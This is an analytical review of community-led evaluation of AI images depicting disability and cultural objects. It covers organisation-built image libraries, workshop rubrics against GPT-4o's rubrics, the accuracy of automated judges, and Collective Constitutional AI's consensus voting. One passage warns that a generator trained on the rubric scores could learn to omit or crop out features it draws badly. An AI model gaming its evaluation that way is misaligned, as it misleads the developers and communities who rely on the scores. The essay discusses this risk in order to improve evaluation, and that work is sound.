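The organisations no longer controlled the wording in the follow-up study. To test the automated judges in the Community Scorers study, the researchers wrote one set of 40 prompts for both organisations, most of which used "dwarfism". This is defensible, because ordinary users will type whatever word they know, but it meant the Kenyan lead had to rate pictures under a term she had not chosen.

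### Organisations as stand-ins for a community

Thieme and colleagues worked through organisations because these have a defined membership and established ways of settling disagreements. They also wanted to avoid assuming that everyone with a disability shares an identity. Blind people in Kenya and the United States may use different devices and want the world to see different things.

An organisation's membership isn't the same as the affected group. Little People of America includes many relatives of average height. The lead of the trust for blind people counted sighted teachers and pupils as part of his community, and one of his first pictures showed a technician repairing Braille machines.

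An organisation's purpose also affects what it wants to show. The trust for blind people promotes education and assistive technology, and its lead tests new devices as part of his job. Almost all his pictures of education showed such devices in use. An association of blind musicians in the same city would probably have built a different image library.

The leads organised their own consultations. The table shows whom they reached and how much the themes changed afterwards, as judged by the researchers.

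| | Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa | Short Stature Society of Kenya | Little People of America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Over 3,000 learners | Over 600 members | Over 7,500 members |
| People consulted | 16 people with vision impairments at a one-day workshop | 57 people of short stature, in individual and group interviews | 5 board members, then a meeting of 18 board members and committee chairs |
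| Groups missing | Rural members, younger children and students | Elderly members | LGBTQ sub-community, inclusion director, young adults coordinator |
| Change to themes | High | Medium | Low |

The themes changed least in the American organisation, which consulted only its leadership. Its board may have agreed with the lead, and three organisations are too few to establish a pattern. But this was the largest of the three, and the director responsible for inclusion was among those missing from its meetings.

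The library included some people whom the consultation had missed. The lead from the trust for blind people later reached farmers, and arranged photographs of children through schools he already knew. Ordinary members of the American dwarfism organisation donated photographs, and many asked who would decide how to describe them. Their lead could tell them that she would, on behalf of the dwarfism community. Members also worried that people might use the pictures for bullying, or that their own faces would appear in generated images, and the researchers gave the leads material to help them respond to these concerns.

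Much still depended on one person in each organisation, the lead, who sorted the pictures, wrote the explanations and gave all the ratings. For the blind trust, the lead also had to be able to see the pictures. Totally blind members, who have the most at stake in these portrayals, can say what a picture should contain, but have to rely on someone else's description to check whether it does.

In a closing survey, all three leads said they were "very" satisfied (4 on a five-point scale) with how their libraries represented their communities. This is encouraging but not very informative, because they had built the libraries themselves and someone from each organisation was an author of the paper. A better test would be to show the libraries to members who had taken no part and to people with the same disability outside the organisations.

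### The demand for balance

The researchers asked each organisation to divide its library evenly, suggesting five themes, each with four sub-themes of about 20 pictures, for a total of about 400. They wanted even numbers because a model trained on an uneven collection might be biased towards its largest themes, and because it would be easier to compare how well a model handled each theme.

Some parts of the communities' lives needed more pictures than others. A few were enough for graduation, but work needed many more to cover formal, informal and creative jobs. The Short Stature Society wanted to show the cultures of 42 Kenyan tribes. The American lead had about 400 types of dwarfism to consider, so dividing the library equally among them would have allowed only one picture of each.

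Some pictures were also hard to find. The blind trust had only seven for the digital economy. People seldom photograph new or rare activities, although these were often the ones the leads most wanted to show. When the blind trust's lead searched online, he found no picture that he considered a good reflection of his community. Instead, he kept finding pictures of a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog.

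Leads responded by splitting, merging or adding sub-themes, which they found slow and mentally tiring. The researchers didn't enforce the numbers strictly. Little People of America used three themes instead of five, with 23 to 46 pictures in each sub-theme.

The need for consent also affected what the libraries could include. After consulting members, the blind trust's lead left out pictures that showed strangers. The American lead avoided asking parents for permission by having adults with dwarfism donate photographs of themselves as children, so some of the children in that library are probably wearing dated clothes.

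Equal numbers affect how the group appears, even though they may look like a neutral technical requirement. An organisation might reasonably want half its pictures to show work, because prejudice harms its members most in employment. The researchers drew five prompts from each of about 20 sub-themes for the rating task, so the structure also influenced what the leads rated. They did not test whether a balanced library trains a better model than one with the proportions a community would have chosen.

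### What the libraries have been used for

Thieme and colleagues produced definitions, photographs and ratings. They did not train or adjust an image generator, so their study can't show whether the process leads to better pictures. They say future work has to establish how best to use the libraries.

As a first step, the Community Scorers study trained a separate automated judge for each organisation. The researchers used a small model, Phi-4-Multimodal, and tested it on new pictures that the same leads had rated. The table shows how closely different judges matched the leads' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. LLaVAScore is an existing measure of how well a picture matches its prompt.

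| Judge | Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa | Short Stature Society of Kenya | Little People of America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 without training | -0.05 | -0.06 | 0.00 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 trained on the lead's ratings | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Training clearly helped. Leaving ties aside, a score of 0.50 means the judge put about three-quarters of picture pairs in the same order as the lead. A score of 0.22 means about 61%, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The trained judges also did better than LLaVAScore for all three organisations, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

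The blind trust's lead was also not entirely consistent. When he rated some of the pictures again six months later, his two sets of ratings agreed at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.24 between him and the judge. In several cases he gave a lower rating the second time because he noticed a blindfold or a misused cane he had missed. The researchers interpret this as his judgement becoming sharper. If so, they had trained the judge on ratings he would no longer give.

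These results provide little evidence about the value of the photographs. The researchers trained the judges on generated pictures and their ratings, and the library contributed mainly through the prompts. They did not train another judge on ratings from someone who had skipped the three months of choosing and consulting, so a well-informed member might have produced an equally good judge by rating 300 pictures in a few days. Other members did not rate the same pictures, so nobody knows how far they would have agreed with their lead.

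The filtering test in the same study, described earlier, kept many badly rated pictures from users but did not change the image generators. Researchers should next adjust a generator using one of the libraries and have members compare its pictures with the original's, without knowing which is which.

Outside researchers may find it difficult to use Little People of America's image library. The organisation says in *LPA-In-AI*, the description that accompanies the library, that it is not open to the public. Anyone who wants to use it for something other than the Microsoft project must apply to the board. Successful applicants can't edit the pictures or create derivative works, and it is unclear whether this restriction would cover a trained model. The organisation also forbids uses in entertainment and pharmaceuticals.

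These restrictions suggest that the organisation has real control, because the original contract asked each organisation to make its dataset openly available. Microsoft says in *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge* that organisations own their libraries and can remove a person's data later if that person asks. However, removing a photograph from a library would not remove what a model had already learned from it. Microsoft has since started similar projects with other groups, as it reports in *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses*.

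### Starting from good or bad pictures

Mack and colleagues instead started with what AI gets wrong, running focus groups in which disabled people reacted to AI-generated pictures. According to Thieme and colleagues' summary, the pictures repeatedly showed disabled people as sad, lonely, inactive or incapable. Equipment was often more prominent than the person using it, which participants called dehumanising.

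In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) gave participants more freedom by asking 21 people with a range of disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs to write and edit prompts in their own words, on topics they chose. This revealed which terms participants preferred, and harms that involved race and class as well as disability. According to Tian and colleagues, the generators often defaulted to white people. Editing the prompts did little to improve the pictures.

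That last result also matters for the libraries, because the generator may still draw the wrong stool even if a carefully chosen photograph leads to an excellent prompt.

People who start from bad pictures can identify the faults of current models fairly quickly, and researchers can turn their complaints into rules. But the rules may go out of date as models change, and they exclude things such as blindfolds without specifying what to show instead, such as farmers.

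Starting from good pictures has the opposite weakness, because people don't donate family photographs to show developers errors such as pointed ears. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that their libraries don't target the errors of particular image generators, and suggest that communities who knew more about those errors could choose pictures to address them.

The burdens on participants also differ. Participants in Bennett and colleagues' study said the pictures they had made harmed them. Thieme and colleagues cite other researchers' warnings that asking marginalised people to dwell on their own marginalisation can exploit them and harm their mental health. The leads in their own study said they felt enjoyment and pride, but they also gave up three days a week for three months. Nobody has compared the two approaches with similar participants, or measured distress in both.

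The Microsoft researchers couldn't shield the leads from every bad picture, because the leads had to rate generated images. They removed clearly offensive images first, and ran a prompt up to ten times to get an acceptable one. The leads still saw a few adults who looked childlike, and some people of average height in images that should have shown someone with dwarfism. The screening protected the leads, but it also means the ratings make the generators look better than they are. Xu and colleagues protected members more fully by having specialists look at the pictures instead, but this gave members less control over what counted as a harm.

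The two approaches can also lead to guidance that seems contradictory. The focus groups and the blind trust's lead both objected to pictures in which the equipment mattered more than the person. A developer who heard only from the focus groups might decide to show less equipment or remove it. But the trust's lead put assistive devices in almost all his pictures of education. He wanted to see the user's hands on the device and other people nearby, and the Kenyan photographs showed how to include devices while keeping the focus on the person.

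## Workshops that turn a community's judgements into scoring rules

A rubric can show other people how to judge new images, which a community lead's rating of "bad" does not. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson and colleagues wrote six rubrics after workshops that lasted at most two hours.

The workshops involved 27 people: ten blind or visually impaired people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India. Researchers from these communities chose two objects for each community. The UK participants discussed the guide cane, held diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. In Tamil Nadu the objects were the Pallanguzhi, a board game in which two players compete for shells or seeds, and the Mridangam,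 a two-headed drum. In Kerala they were the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam (snake boat), a long racing boat.

Rules are easier to write for objects than for people. The facilitator asked the British participants to judge only the cane, not the scene around it, so a picture could pass the guide-cane rubric even if it showed an old man in a blindfold holding the cane.

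### Building the guide-cane rubric

Social scientists have long had to turn vague ideas such as job satisfaction into numbers. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI should work in the same way. The method has three steps, which *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* takes from a 2001 paper by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier:

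- *Define the concept.* Decide what makes a picture of a guide cane appropriate, and write it down precisely.
- *Build the instrument.* Turn the definition into something that produces a score, such as a checklist for a person or a prompt for a judge model.
- *Apply it.* Score the pictures.

Keeping the steps apart lets people who know about canes argue over the definition without knowing how a judge model works.

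Each blind participant came with a partner, usually a sighted friend or relative. The facilitator read out descriptions of up to ten pictures, some generated and some real, and asked whether a company that supplies pictures for slide decks could show each one to its users. She then asked which features mattered most and which could vary. The Indian participants met in groups of four or five instead, rated 16 generated pictures of one object, and could argue with one another. Their session was longer, but they each received a voucher for 500 rupees, less than £5, while the British participants received £75.

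The researchers separated what people said into visible features and reasons. Participants imagined holding each cane, and they objected to canes that looked like walking sticks because sighted people are the main users of those. These reasons became the rubric's two themes: a blind person must be able to use the object, and viewers must not confuse it with something that sighted people use. Under the themes came seven yes/no criteria:

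- The cane is not deformed.
- The handle is not curved.
- The cane is shaped like a long stick, about five feet.
- The body has white sections.
- There is a tip at the bottom.
- It is not a wooden walking stick.
- It has no decorative stripes, like a candy cane.

A picture has to meet all seven criteria to count as appropriate. The researchers left out every feature that participants strongly disagreed about, such as red reflective tape on canes, which some accepted and others didn't. They also left out features that participants consistently treated as less essential.

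In Delgado and colleagues' terms, this is consultation. Participants attended once, four to eight community members discussed each object, and the researchers drafted the rules. There is a practical reason to have researchers do the drafting. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), which followed a team building a chatbot, found that even professionals had trouble writing criteria for an automated judge. One kept thinking about what she wanted from the chatbot instead of how a judge should score it. Others wanted more time to connect the criteria with their own work.

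### Community rubrics and GPT-4o's rubrics

Developers often have a language model write the rubric instead of holding a workshop. Johnson and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to write one rubric per object, then compared these with the workshop rubrics.

| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | Community rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | Requires a screen or display for visual feedback | Rules out devices shaped like laptops or calculators with a screen |
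| Guide cane | Requires a red band near the bottom; accepts any comfortable handle | Has no rule on red tape; rules out curved handles |
| Mridangam | Allows some carving; omits the black membrane on the drumheads | Rules out detailed patterns; requires the membrane on both heads |
| Pallanguzhi | Requires exactly seven pits in a row | Requires at least five |
| Chundan Vallam | Requires decoration such as colourful flags | Requires a plain wooden bow |
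| Kasavu saree | Accepts cotton or silk | Accepts only cotton |

GPT-4o's notetaker rubric was the worst. It required a screen, but many notetakers have none because blind users can't read one, so the rubric would have rejected correct pictures and rewarded wrong ones. GPT-4o's saree rubric largely overlapped with the community's. It included the gold border, which one participant considered decisive ("if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree").

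Most of these differences are matters of fact. The researchers could have learned about the membrane, which affects the drum's tone, from a drum maker or a good encyclopaedia. The gap in the table is therefore partly due to GPT-4o's limited information about notetakers and drums. That model dates from 2024, and a current one might make fewer of these mistakes.

The keyboard on a notetaker is different, because some notetakers have the QWERTY layout of an ordinary computer and others have a few large keys for typing braille. Participants consistently preferred pictures with braille keys, which emphasise touch and suit their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology. Knowledge of the devices alone could not have produced that preference. Under the self-determination argument, the group should make this kind of choice among accurate portrayals.

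Yet the finished rubric accepts keyboards with or without braille keys. Johnson and colleagues present the preference for braille keys as a reason to consult people even when a model has its facts right, but it can't have changed any picture's score. They don't explain why the rubric leaves it out. Yes/no requirements can't express a preference between two acceptable options, and requiring braille keys would have failed accurate pictures. A rubric with a third answer, or a separate list of preferences for the generator's prompt, could have included the preference.

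The researchers also did not ask human experts, such as a braille teacher, a museum curator or a manufacturer, to write a rubric, so the results can't show whether a developer needs members of the group or just someone who knows the object. They compared the wording of the rubrics but did not score pictures with GPT-4o's versions to see how many verdicts would change. On other tasks, scores do depend on who writes the rubric. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that scores from model-written rubrics correlated only moderately with scores from human-written ones, at 0.33 to 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was highest when the model could first look up human-written rubrics for similar requests, so a few rubrics from workshops might help a model draft others.

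Consultation could also start from a draft. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing members of a community a model's rubric and holding full workshops only if they find serious faults. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) similarly asks people to test and improve an existing definition of erasure. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) treats feedback from at least one stakeholder as part of what makes a definition legitimate. Starting from a draft would probably save a lot of time for canes and drums. However, people may be better at spotting a wrong rule than a missing one, and several of GPT-4o's worst faults were omissions.

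### Whether the rubrics capture what participants said

To check the rubrics, the researchers applied them by hand to the 84 pictures from the workshops. The verdicts matched the majority of participants for 90% of the British pictures and 83% of the Indian ones. But the researchers had written the rubrics from the participants' comments on the same pictures, so a good match was likely. They acknowledge this and say that new pictures and new judgements would be a better test.

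The match is also less impressive where participants disliked nearly everything. They accepted only two of the 16 drums. The Mridangam rubric rejected all 16, so it scored 88% without identifying either acceptable drum. For the other five objects, the rubrics beat a rule of rejecting everything by between 6 percentage points (the boat) and 31 (the saree).

Participants disagreed about 33% of the pictures overall, with the rate ranging from 13% for the boat to 63% for the board game. Only four people discussed each of these two objects, and the researchers counted ties as rejections, so one more participant could have reversed some of the verdicts.

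A rubric also has to work for someone who wasn't at the workshop. For a later test, the researcher who had run the workshops on each object labelled new pictures of it, and a colleague who hadn't met the participants then labelled the same pictures. They agreed on 88 to 100% of the pictures for five of the objects, but on only 64% of the canes. The colleague had read "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two white sections, when one was enough. The colleague also failed sarees with any decoration, because the rubric ruled out "heavy embellishments". Participants had been happy with a richly woven border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree, but the rubric left this out.

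Rewording would fix the first of these misreadings. It would not be enough for the saree, which probably needs example pictures with notes, because the person applying the rule has to know what participants thought was too much. The definition and the instrument are harder to separate than the three-step method suggests.

### An automated judge and a rule that rejects everything

For the new test, the researchers generated 50 pictures of each object, ten from each of five image generators. GPT-4o received each picture with the rubric and answered yes or no to every criterion. Averaged over five runs, its final verdict agreed with the researcher's for 78 to 88% of the pictures, depending on the object.

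When a researcher applied the rubric, only four of the 50 pictures of notetakers were acceptable. A judge that ignored the pictures and always said no would therefore have been right 92% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. The table gives the same comparison for all six objects. Its last two columns are calculated from the agreement rates that Johnson and colleagues report separately for acceptable and unacceptable pictures.

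| Object | Acceptable pictures | GPT-4o's agreement with the researcher | Agreement if every picture is rejected | Acceptable share of the pictures GPT-4o passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% | 26% | 0.74 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% | 33% | 0.56 |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% | 36% | 0.81 |
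| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% | 50% | 0.88 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% | 0% | – |

Across all 300 pictures, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 83% of the time, while rejecting every picture would have scored 85%. GPT-4o did better than rejecting everything only on the guide cane, and it tied on the saree. In an average run it passed about 68 pictures, of which about 30 were acceptable.

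A judge that rejects everything is useless even when its raw agreement is high, so raw agreement must be the wrong measure. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend instead averaging the share of acceptable pictures that the judge passes and the share of unacceptable ones that it rejects. Rejecting everything then scores 0.5, as does guessing. In their example, 8.3% of the items are violations, nearly the same proportion as the acceptable notetakers. The judge with the higher raw accuracy (90% against 85%) misses 43% of the violations, while the other misses 24% and has the better balanced accuracy.

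By balanced accuracy, GPT-4o looks reasonably good on canes, sarees and drums, but barely better than guessing on the board game. However, balanced accuracy doesn't measure how many bad pictures will get through to users. Using GPT-4o as a filter would raise the share of acceptable notetaker pictures that users see from one in twelve to about a quarter, so most would still be wrong.

Developers also use judges to compare generators, and here the errors have a different effect. If *x* is the true share of acceptable pictures, Collot and colleagues show that the judge will report

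*y* = *a*·*x* + *b*·(1 − *x*),

where *a* is the share of acceptable pictures that it passes and *b* the share of unacceptable ones that it wrongly passes. For notetakers, *a* is 0.65 and *b* is 0.17. One generator, GPT Image-1, drew acceptable notetakers 40% of the time, and the other four never did. If the judge's error rates were the same for every generator, it would report about 36% for GPT Image-1 and 17% for the others. The ranking would be right, but the gap would shrink from 40 points to 19, and four generators that had never drawn a proper notetaker would get credit for doing so.

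These figures rest on very few acceptable pictures. The 0.65 comes from four acceptable pictures of notetakers, and the boat has no figure because none of its 50 pictures was acceptable. Better image generators would help. GPT Image-1 produced 29 of the 44 acceptable pictures in the whole test, and with more pictures of that quality, rejecting every picture would no longer seem competitive.

The human labels came from researchers, not the community. Participants never saw the 300 new pictures, so the agreement figures measure how closely GPT-4o matches one researcher applying a rubric. On the canes, GPT-4o agreed with that researcher on 84% of the pictures, while a second researcher agreed on 64%.

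### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers should also be able to use a rubric to see what to fix, which requires the judge to assess each criterion correctly. Johnson and colleagues found agreement above 80% on 44% of the 48 criteria in the six rubrics, and below 50% on a tenth of them. For example, GPT-4o accepted the braille in 66% of the notetaker pictures, but only 10% showed dots in a valid arrangement.

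High agreement can mislead here too. GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with the researcher on whether a cane was deformed for 84% of the canes, but it detected only 11% of the deformed ones. The study's example of an easy criterion is the cane's white colour, with 98% agreement, but every cane in the test had white on it, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have caught a brown one. Of the 48 criteria, 45 were each broken by at least one picture, and GPT-4o missed more than half of the violations for 30 of those 45.

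The final verdicts were better than this because a bad picture usually has several faults and the judge needs to notice only one to reject it, whereas an acceptable picture must pass every question. If a judge answered each of the notetaker rubric's nine questions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass only 63% of acceptable pictures (0.95⁹). Adding criteria therefore makes a rubric more complete but also makes the judge more likely to reject an acceptable picture.

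Weak criteria would be a more serious problem if a developer trained a generator on the scores. Six of the ten criteria for the snake boat apply only if oarsmen are visible, and the researchers did not mark pictures down when a feature was out of view. A generator could therefore learn to leave out the crew or crop away the parts it draws badly. Nobody has trained a generator on these rubrics, but a simple remedy would be for participants to say which features must be visible.

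Johnson and colleagues did not try to optimize GPT-4o's performance. They asked all the questions about a picture in one prompt and did not rewrite criteria on which it performed poorly.

### Newer judges

The closest tests of newer judges use other rubrics. In *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a general test of models that handle several media, a judge agreed with people on 66.5% of verdicts about images. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect.

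The most relevant test is *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 19 people from five African communities scored 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, from 0 to 100, for how well each fitted the community. Five newer models, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories. Both the people and the models used a rubric written by the researchers, so the study tests whether judges can apply a community's standards and does not test participant-written rules.

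| Community | Judges' correlation with the human scores | Agreement among the human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.82–0.89 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.67–0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.50–0.64 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.39–0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.26–0.40 | 0.60–0.63 |

Disagreement among the raters may explain the poor result for Xichangana, where they gave nearly every story a low score. It can't explain the gap between the Luo and AmaXhosa results, because the raters in those two groups agreed with one another about equally well. With only about 40 stories per community, the figures are uncertain, but a developer who had tested a judge on Luo stories alone would have had far too much confidence in it.

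The judges also got the level of the scores wrong, rating the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than the community did, while two of them rated the Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low. One complaint from the Xichangana community was that the stories, written in fluent Portuguese, sounded Brazilian. Other faults would be hard to put into a checklist. An AmaXhosa rater said that people of any culture could have told one of the stories, which contained no errors but nothing specific to AmaXhosa culture.

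Checklists seem to help where the answer is checkable. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM judges on two sets of questions and answers that Indian communities had helped to build. On one set, five judges agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with each other on whether an answer had met the stated task. The figure fell to 58% and 66% on two more subjective questions, about language and made-up content. The judges still agreed with one another on those questions about as much as people did. A developer might wrongly conclude from the judges' agreement that they were right, and averaging their scores would not remove the mistakes they share.

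Rules about objects look checkable, but a question that is easy for a blind person or a drummer may be hard for a model. Another option is to train a model on people's judgements. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a small judge to assess how well pictures fit a culture, and it picked the better picture in 83% of 3,323 pairs. That would help a developer choose between candidates, but it doesn't show whether the better picture is good enough, which the workshop rubrics try to establish.

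### Red tape and other disputed features

If a rubric drops a disputed feature, whether that feature appears depends on the image generator. Red tape on a guide cane, for example, often signals that its user is deafblind. A generator that put tape on every cane would mislabel most blind people as deafblind. Deafblind people would be left out if it never added tape. Either generator could get a perfect score under the community rubric, while GPT-4o's rubric would require the first mistake by demanding tape on every cane.

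Johnson and colleagues accept that keeping only the criteria that participants agree on may reproduce the dominant view within a group. They suggest that participants could discuss disputed features until they agree, or that researchers could use scores that allow more than one right answer. The second approach suits tape better, because a generator can include it in some pictures and leave it out of others.

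There is evidence that a single score hides differences of opinion. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five American and five Chinese raters about 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and buildings. The subjects included convenience store food, which Americans tend to associate with low quality and people in mainland China tend to associate with fresh meals. Raters within each country agreed well, but the two countries' average ratings were almost unrelated (correlation −0.12). Scores from six judge models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were closer overall to the Chinese raters' scores, with an average error of 1.03 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.37 for the Americans'.

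The models don't necessarily hold Chinese views. They seldom gave either of the two lowest ratings, and the Chinese raters usually gave higher ratings than the Americans to the disputed pictures that Lee and colleagues deliberately included. Telling a model to answer as an American only partly corrected the difference. Five people per country are too few to represent a nation, but a single average would still have described neither group. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

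For the guide cane, separate scores would mean one rubric that allows red tape and another that forbids it. This soon becomes unwieldy, since covering every combination of four disputed features would take 16 rubrics. A developer could instead keep the same pass mark and report how often each disputed feature appears. If nine in ten generated canes had red tape, blind and deafblind people could both recognise the problem without agreeing on what a single cane should look like.

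## A controlled training experiment comparing principles from the public and from a developer

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model behaves differently when outsiders write its rules. None of the image studies described so far can show this for image generators, because none trained a generator on participants' guidance. The experiment trained two versions of one model, one using principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on, and the other using principles written by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The models date from 2023 and are long out of date, but this is still the most direct comparison of the two sources. The participants were the general public, not an affected group.

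Both versions used Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. The model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer using a principle and rewrites it, then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, a grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. Further training rewards the model for giving the kind of answer the grader picks. People still rate answers for helpfulness, but the written principles replace human ratings of harm.

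### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

Anthropic ran the vote with an outside organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which its tools did not track. Participants also had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in unscreened pilots had submitted off-topic statements. This screening was practical, but it excluded people who had never heard of these models, even though the models also write about them.

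The participants used Polis, voting software that several governments have used for public consultations. It shows one short statement at a time, and the voter can agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. The researchers supplied 21 *seed statements* to start the process, because pilot participants who had no examples were often confused and made proposals that were out of scope.

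Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per participant. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed about three quarters of the statements because they were duplicates, nonsense, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, in which organisers rejected a little under half of the submitted statements. Some of the difference may be due to the number of duplicates and nonsense entries.

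Each participant voted on about a seventh of the surviving statements, so a typical statement received at most 139 votes. A group that makes up 1% of the population would have had about ten members in the sample, and they would have cast one or two of the votes on that statement.

Polis doesn't show every statement equally often, either. According to Gelauff, the version in use from 2018 to early 2025 favoured statements that people agreed with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone had accepted had 121 times the priority of an otherwise similar one that everyone had rejected. Huang and colleagues used a modified version and may have changed this. If they didn't, a statement that its first few voters rejected had little chance of being shown to anyone else.

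The researchers ranked the 275 statements by a measure of agreement, which is explained in the next part. They had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so they took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public. The cut-off score was 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. They wanted the two documents to be similar so that the training would be more likely to work. However, this made the number of public ideas included depend on the number in Anthropic's constitution.

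The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded the results as instructions for the grader. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

Merging statements can change how much influence an idea has. Three statements about people with disabilities became one principle, while Anthropic's constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless". If the grader draws each principle equally often, an idea that appears six times has more influence than one that appears once. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), an earlier account of the project, reports that the team was unsure about removing duplicates, since keeping them would have preserved majority opinions better.

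### How the agreement score treats minorities

The measure of agreement is called *group-aware consensus*. Polis first sorts voters into clusters with similar voting records. For each cluster, it estimates the probability that a random member would agree with a statement *s*, and the score is the product of these probabilities:

GAC(*s*) = *P*₁(*s*) × *P*₂(*s*) × … × *P*ₖ(*s*)

Here *k* is the number of clusters and *P*₁(*s*) is the probability of agreement in the first cluster. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if at least one cluster has no one who agrees.

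This vote had two clusters, with 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid entries. Suppose 95% of the larger cluster and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. That is 76% of all voters, but the score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so the statement fails. In the real vote, a similar lack of consensus between the clusters kept out a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

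The score gives much less protection to a small group whose members are spread across the clusters. Suppose blind people make up 5% of each cluster and all reject a statement about blindness that everyone else accepts. The score is 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, so the statement passes easily. To block it on their own, they would have to make up 15% of both clusters (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225). Even if they all belonged to the smaller cluster, they would be only 14% of it, and the statement would still score 0.86.

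Such a group would also struggle to get its own rule accepted, because a pass doesn't count as agreement. If blind people proposed a rule about guide canes, and 30% of each cluster passed because they knew nothing about canes, the score could not exceed 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Statements that everyone feels able to judge tend to score higher, and those are usually general, so most of the criteria from the guide-cane workshops would probably have failed.

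A statement's score also depends on the number of clusters. A statement with 90% agreement in every cluster scores 0.81 with two clusters, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four, so it would pass with three and fail with four. Gelauff found that Polis always produces between two and five clusters, and that it reported two clusters in three-quarters of conversations. Recalculating the clusters from the final votes gave a different number in 42 of 112 conversations. Finding two clusters is therefore weak evidence that Americans fall into two camps on AI.

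Two of the researchers' seed statements asked the AI to prioritise marginalised communities and to correct historical injustices. Neither is among the 75 principles. Huang and colleagues don't report the statements' scores, but presumably voters disagreed about them. A statement opposing the use of diversity, equity and inclusion principles in training failed too, because few voters in either cluster supported it.

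Other selection rules would treat minorities differently. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) also judges a set of statements by proportional representation and by how far the least-covered opinion is from the nearest selected statement. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping some disputed principles in the document. Each "contested" principle would have a main version and one or more minority versions, with a record of who proposed each and why. The same people would draft all the versions, so that the minority versions were not worse written. A model could then present the whole range of views, use a minority version where it applied, or refer the matter to a person.

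To qualify, a disagreement would have to persist after informed discussion, concern values rather than facts, and belong to a constituency rather than scattered individuals. The last condition would be hard to check in Huang and colleagues' vote, because they chose not to analyse the results by demographic group. They were worried about privacy and didn't want to claim that the votes represented particular groups. Beltoff and colleagues have tested their procedure only in simulations, where it remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the decision-making committee acted in good faith. They haven't trained a model on a constitution with minority versions.

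### Portrayal in the two constitutions

Huang and colleagues found roughly 50% overlap between the concepts in the two constitutions. Some of this overlap came from the researchers, who drew on Anthropic's document for seven of the 21 seed statements. Both constitutions contain the principle "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", which matches one of those seven seeds. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference because there were so many other statements to vote on. That may be true of the public constitution as a whole, but the overlap would probably have been smaller without the seeds.

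The public list puts more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility than Anthropic's does. More than half of the public principles describe behaviour to encourage, while Anthropic's list puts more emphasis on behaviour to avoid.

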